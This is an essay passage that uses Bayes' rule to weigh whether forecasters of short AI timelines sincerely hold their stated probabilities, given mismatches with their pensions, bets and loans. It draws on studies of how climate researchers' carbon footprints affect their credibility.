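Suppose a critic starts out thinking that a forecaster is four times as likely to be sincere as to be professing. Sincere people fail to act on a forecast like hers half the time, and insincere people two thirds of the time. The first rate is near the top of the range that experimenters have found in games. The second is below 100% because people who don't hold a forecast often do what it recommends for other reasons, such as better pay. The critic then finds one mismatch:

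4/1 × (1/2) / (2/3) = 3/1

The chance that she is sincere has fallen from 80% to 75%, which is a small change for something critics often treat as proof.

Half of sincere people fail this test, so a failure could at most halve the odds that someone is sincere, even if every insincere person failed it. Stronger evidence of insincerity has to come from a test that sincere people rarely fail.

Several mismatches can add up if they are independent, meaning that once we know whether she is sincere, one failure doesn't make another more likely:

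| Independent mismatches | Odds that she is sincere | Chance that she is sincere |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 3 | 1.7 to 1 | 63% |
| 5 | 0.95 to 1 | 49% |
| 10 | 0.23 to 1 | 18% |

Mismatches in one person's life are often not independent. If the forecaster never looks at her finances, that one habit explains why she hasn't changed her pension, her mortgage or her life insurance. In the extreme case, where anyone who neglects one neglects them all, the second and third mismatches add no evidence and the odds stay at 3 to 1. A critic would learn more from one decision about money, one about work and one about where to live.

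The critic also has to count the decisions that fit her forecast. At the rates above, half of sincere people's decisions fit, compared with a third of insincere people's, so each fitting decision multiplies the odds that she is sincere by 1.5. Suppose the odds start at 4 to 1, and the critic examines ten independent decisions and finds five that fit and five that don't. The five mismatches alone would lower the odds to about even, but all ten decisions together raise them to about 7 to 1, because five mismatches in ten is what we would expect from a sincere person. A critic who publishes only the mismatches can therefore make a sincere forecaster look doubtful even if every report is accurate.

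Bayes' rule works with more than two explanations as well. Say the critic gives a 40% chance to habit, 30% to unusual wants, 20% to a lower credence and 10% to professing. A friend then brings the forecaster a form that would bring her plan into line with her forecast in five minutes. If she would sign it 60% of the time in the case of habit, and 10% of the time otherwise, her signature raises the chance of habit to 80%:

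(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.8

If she leaves the form unsigned, the probability that habit explains the mismatch falls to 23%, and unusual wants become the most likely explanation at 39%. The form takes the critic very little effort and distinguishes between the explanations better than rechecking her bank statements would.

### Three verdicts

Under most assumptions, paying into a matched pension makes sense for the 35-year-old who says 50% by 2030, whether or not she believes her forecast. The odds that she believes it therefore stay at 4 to 1. They would fall if her choices of work, home and long commitments also fitted a credence of 5%, and she had made each choice separately. Five such mismatches, with no evidence on the other side, would bring the odds to about even, and we should then say that we don't know whether she believes it.

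Now take someone who claims a 99% chance of extinction within ten years and pays unmatched money into an account that he can't touch until old age. Suppose we again start at 4 to 1 that he holds the credence he states, which is generous, since people often say "99%" when they mean "very likely". Suppose also that habit is so strong that only half of people who were truly 99% sure would have stopped paying, while a tenth of everyone else would have stopped for other reasons. His payments then lower the odds to about 2.2 to 1:

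4/1 × 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 2.2/1

His excuse is reasonable until someone puts the form in front of him and asks him to decide today. If 5% of people who were 99% sure would carry on, compared with 80% of the others, and he carries on, the odds that he holds the 99% credence fall by a factor of 16. The probability that he holds it is now about 12%. He probably doesn't hold it, though he may well hold 60%, and nothing so far shows that he was trying to deceive anyone.

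The third person refuses a prepaid bet on extinction. If she gives extinction by 2030 only a 10% chance, Caplan's terms are probably bad by her own estimate, and her refusal is no evidence that she doesn't hold her stated credence.

Someone who claims 99% should accept almost any terms, but he might refuse because he dislikes debt or fears for his house. Suppose 60% of people who were really 99% sure would refuse the first offer, compared with 95% of others. His refusal lowers the odds that he holds his stated credence from 4 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1. The critic should ask why he refused and remove the obstacle. If he was worried about his house or his reputation, a regulated lender could offer him a few hundred dollars, privately and without security. Suppose 20% of the believers who refused the first offer would also refuse this one, compared with 95% of the others who refused. If he refuses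 again, the chance that he holds his stated credence drops to about 35%. It should drop further if he raises a new objection each time the critic removes the last one.

Offering different terms can also show roughly what he does believe. Someone who would pay up to 2% a year on an ordinary loan should accept $100 today in return for repaying $300 in ten years if his credence in extinction by then is above about 59%. He should agree to repay $1,000 if it is above about 88%. If he accepts the $300 deal and refuses the $1,000 deal, with no other reason for refusing, his credence is probably between those two figures.

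### When the account of belief matters

All the accounts of belief lead to the same verdict on the 35-year-old with the pension, because her words and conduct match. They also lead to the same verdict on someone who says 99% on stage but privately thinks 20%, because he neither judges the probability to be 99% nor acts as if it were.

The theories disagree about someone who sincerely judges the probability to be 99% every time he thinks about it, but keeps saving after he has seen the form and refused the loan. An intellectualist would still count him as a believer. Schwitzgebel would call him an in-between case at best. An interpretivist would stop attributing the 99% credence to him if they could find no desire that made sense of his choices.

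The accounts also differ about what the odds measure. An intellectualist treats a person's conduct only as evidence of whether their judgment is sincere, so a recording of their private thoughts could outweigh any number of mismatches. Schwitzgebel treats conduct as part of believing, so if enough of it conflicts with what they say they believe, no recording could show that they fully believe it.

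### What a mismatch does to a speaker's credibility

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has explained why people care so much about mismatches. We learn most of what we know from others, who can gain by misleading us. We can protect ourselves by looking for acts whose downsides would deter someone who didn't believe what they were saying. Henrich calls these acts credibility-enhancing displays. If a man tells you that a mushroom is safe and then eats it, you have more reason to trust him than if he had only told you. The Center for Mind and Culture describes how Henrich applies the idea to religious rituals.

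In *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility and the impact of their advice* (2016), Attari, Krantz and Weber had people read one of 18 short descriptions of a climate researcher who recommended using less energy. Those who read that the researcher had a large carbon footprint found the researcher much less credible and were less inclined to save energy themselves, whether or not they thought climate change was important.

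The same team repeated the test with 3,646 Americans in *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support* (2019). In the scenario, an audience member at a talk asks a distinguished researcher about his energy use at home. In one version he has a modest house and green electricity, and in the other a large house with high bills. On a scale from –1 to +1, his credibility averaged 0.51 with the modest house and 0.07 with the large one, close to the original study's 0.55 and 0.00.

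That gap somewhat overstates how far people stopped trusting his science. Two of the six statements behind the score were about his conduct, saying that his behaviour matched his advice and that he had good reasons for it. Anyone who understood the story would give the first a lower score. Support for the policies he recommended, such as a carbon tax, fell much less, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Support for renewable energy, which was already popular, fell too little to distinguish from chance.

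Audiences seem to allow for constraints. According to Behavioral Scientist's *No One’s Perfect*, people judged researchers more harshly for energy use at home than for flying, although flying adds much more to a researcher's footprint. Attari and colleagues suggest that many people excuse the flights as part of the job. People also forgave past behaviour. In another experiment, with 1,772 people, researchers who had cut back from high energy use were about as credible as those with small footprints.

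A more extreme display doesn't necessarily persuade more people. Sparkman and Attari (2020), in *Credibility, communication, and climate change*, studied both inconsistent advocates and those whose virtue might put people off. *New work*, a summary on Attari's website, reports that inconsistency hurt experts much more than neighbours, and that highly sustainable advocates had no more influence than somewhat sustainable ones, and perhaps slightly less. A forecaster who empties her pension may therefore give good evidence of her sincerity and still fail to persuade anyone.

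In all these studies the speaker was giving advice or promoting a cause, whereas most forecasters with short timelines only state a probability. Readers can fairly call a forecaster a hypocrite if she tells them to stop saving while she keeps paying into her own pension for no special reason, but a forecaster who just publishes a distribution hasn't asked anyone to do what she doesn't do. The charge is also less apt if she admits the mismatch. Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible when they practice what they preach* (2016), for example, reports Attari saying that climate researchers, "including the three authors of this study", needed to make strong efforts to cut their own footprints.

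Critics should also check whether their own views are affecting their verdict. Niella, Navajas and Deroy (2025), in *Climate hypocrisy attacks are bipartisan, but their psychological impact is unequal*, compared reactions to politicians who did something bad for the climate, such as using a private jet. People found the act less acceptable when the politician had also spoken up for the climate than when he had said nothing. This difference was smaller among people who supported climate policies, and also when the politician was from their own side. Someone who thinks short timelines are nonsense will probably find a forecaster's pension more damning than someone who shares her forecast would. The two should therefore agree on what would count as a mismatch before looking at her finances.

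### Whether the forecast is true

People can lose faith in a speaker without changing their minds about the subject. In *Leading by example from high-status individuals*, Westlake, Demski and Pidgeon (2024) had 1,267 people in the UK read about climate change and what people could do about it. Most read an interview with a fictional politician or celebrity who recommended flying less, eating less meat and similar changes. The speaker said either that they had made these changes for the past two years or that they had not made them yet.

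The answer greatly affected what readers thought of the speaker. On a scale from –3 to +3, they rated the speaker's belief that climate change is serious, and commitment to tackling it, at 2.20 on average after a yes and –0.09 after a no. But the two groups were about equally concerned about climate change themselves, and about equally likely to think the speaker exaggerated it. The answer had only a small effect on readers' willingness to change their own lives. Those who read a yes were no more willing than a third group who read the same recommendations without a speaker, and those who read a no were slightly less willing than either group.

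The readers were right to separate the two questions. Suppose you would give transformative AI by 2030 a 10% chance without hearing from the forecaster, and 20% if you were sure that she sincerely believed in her 50%. Suppose also that her forecast would tell you nothing if she were only professing it. If you think there is an 80% chance that she is sincere, your credence should be

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%

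If a verdict against her lowers the chance that she is sincere to 35%, your credence in her claim should fall to 13.5%. Even proof that she was merely professing would only return it to the 10% you held before she spoke. If she has published a model or data, you can check them yourself, and how she lives doesn't affect whether they are right.

The explanation for a mismatch also affects how you should use her number. If she hasn't got round to changing her pension, you can keep giving her forecast the same weight. If she has no settled credence, it is better to treat her 50% as a rough range. If she really believes 5%, that belief could be evidence against the forecast. Suppose she works at a leading AI company, has seen models that the public hasn't, and has just signed up for a ten-year plan that makes sense only if transformative AI is far off. You might then reasonably go below 10%, but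 only after ruling out other reasons for signing.
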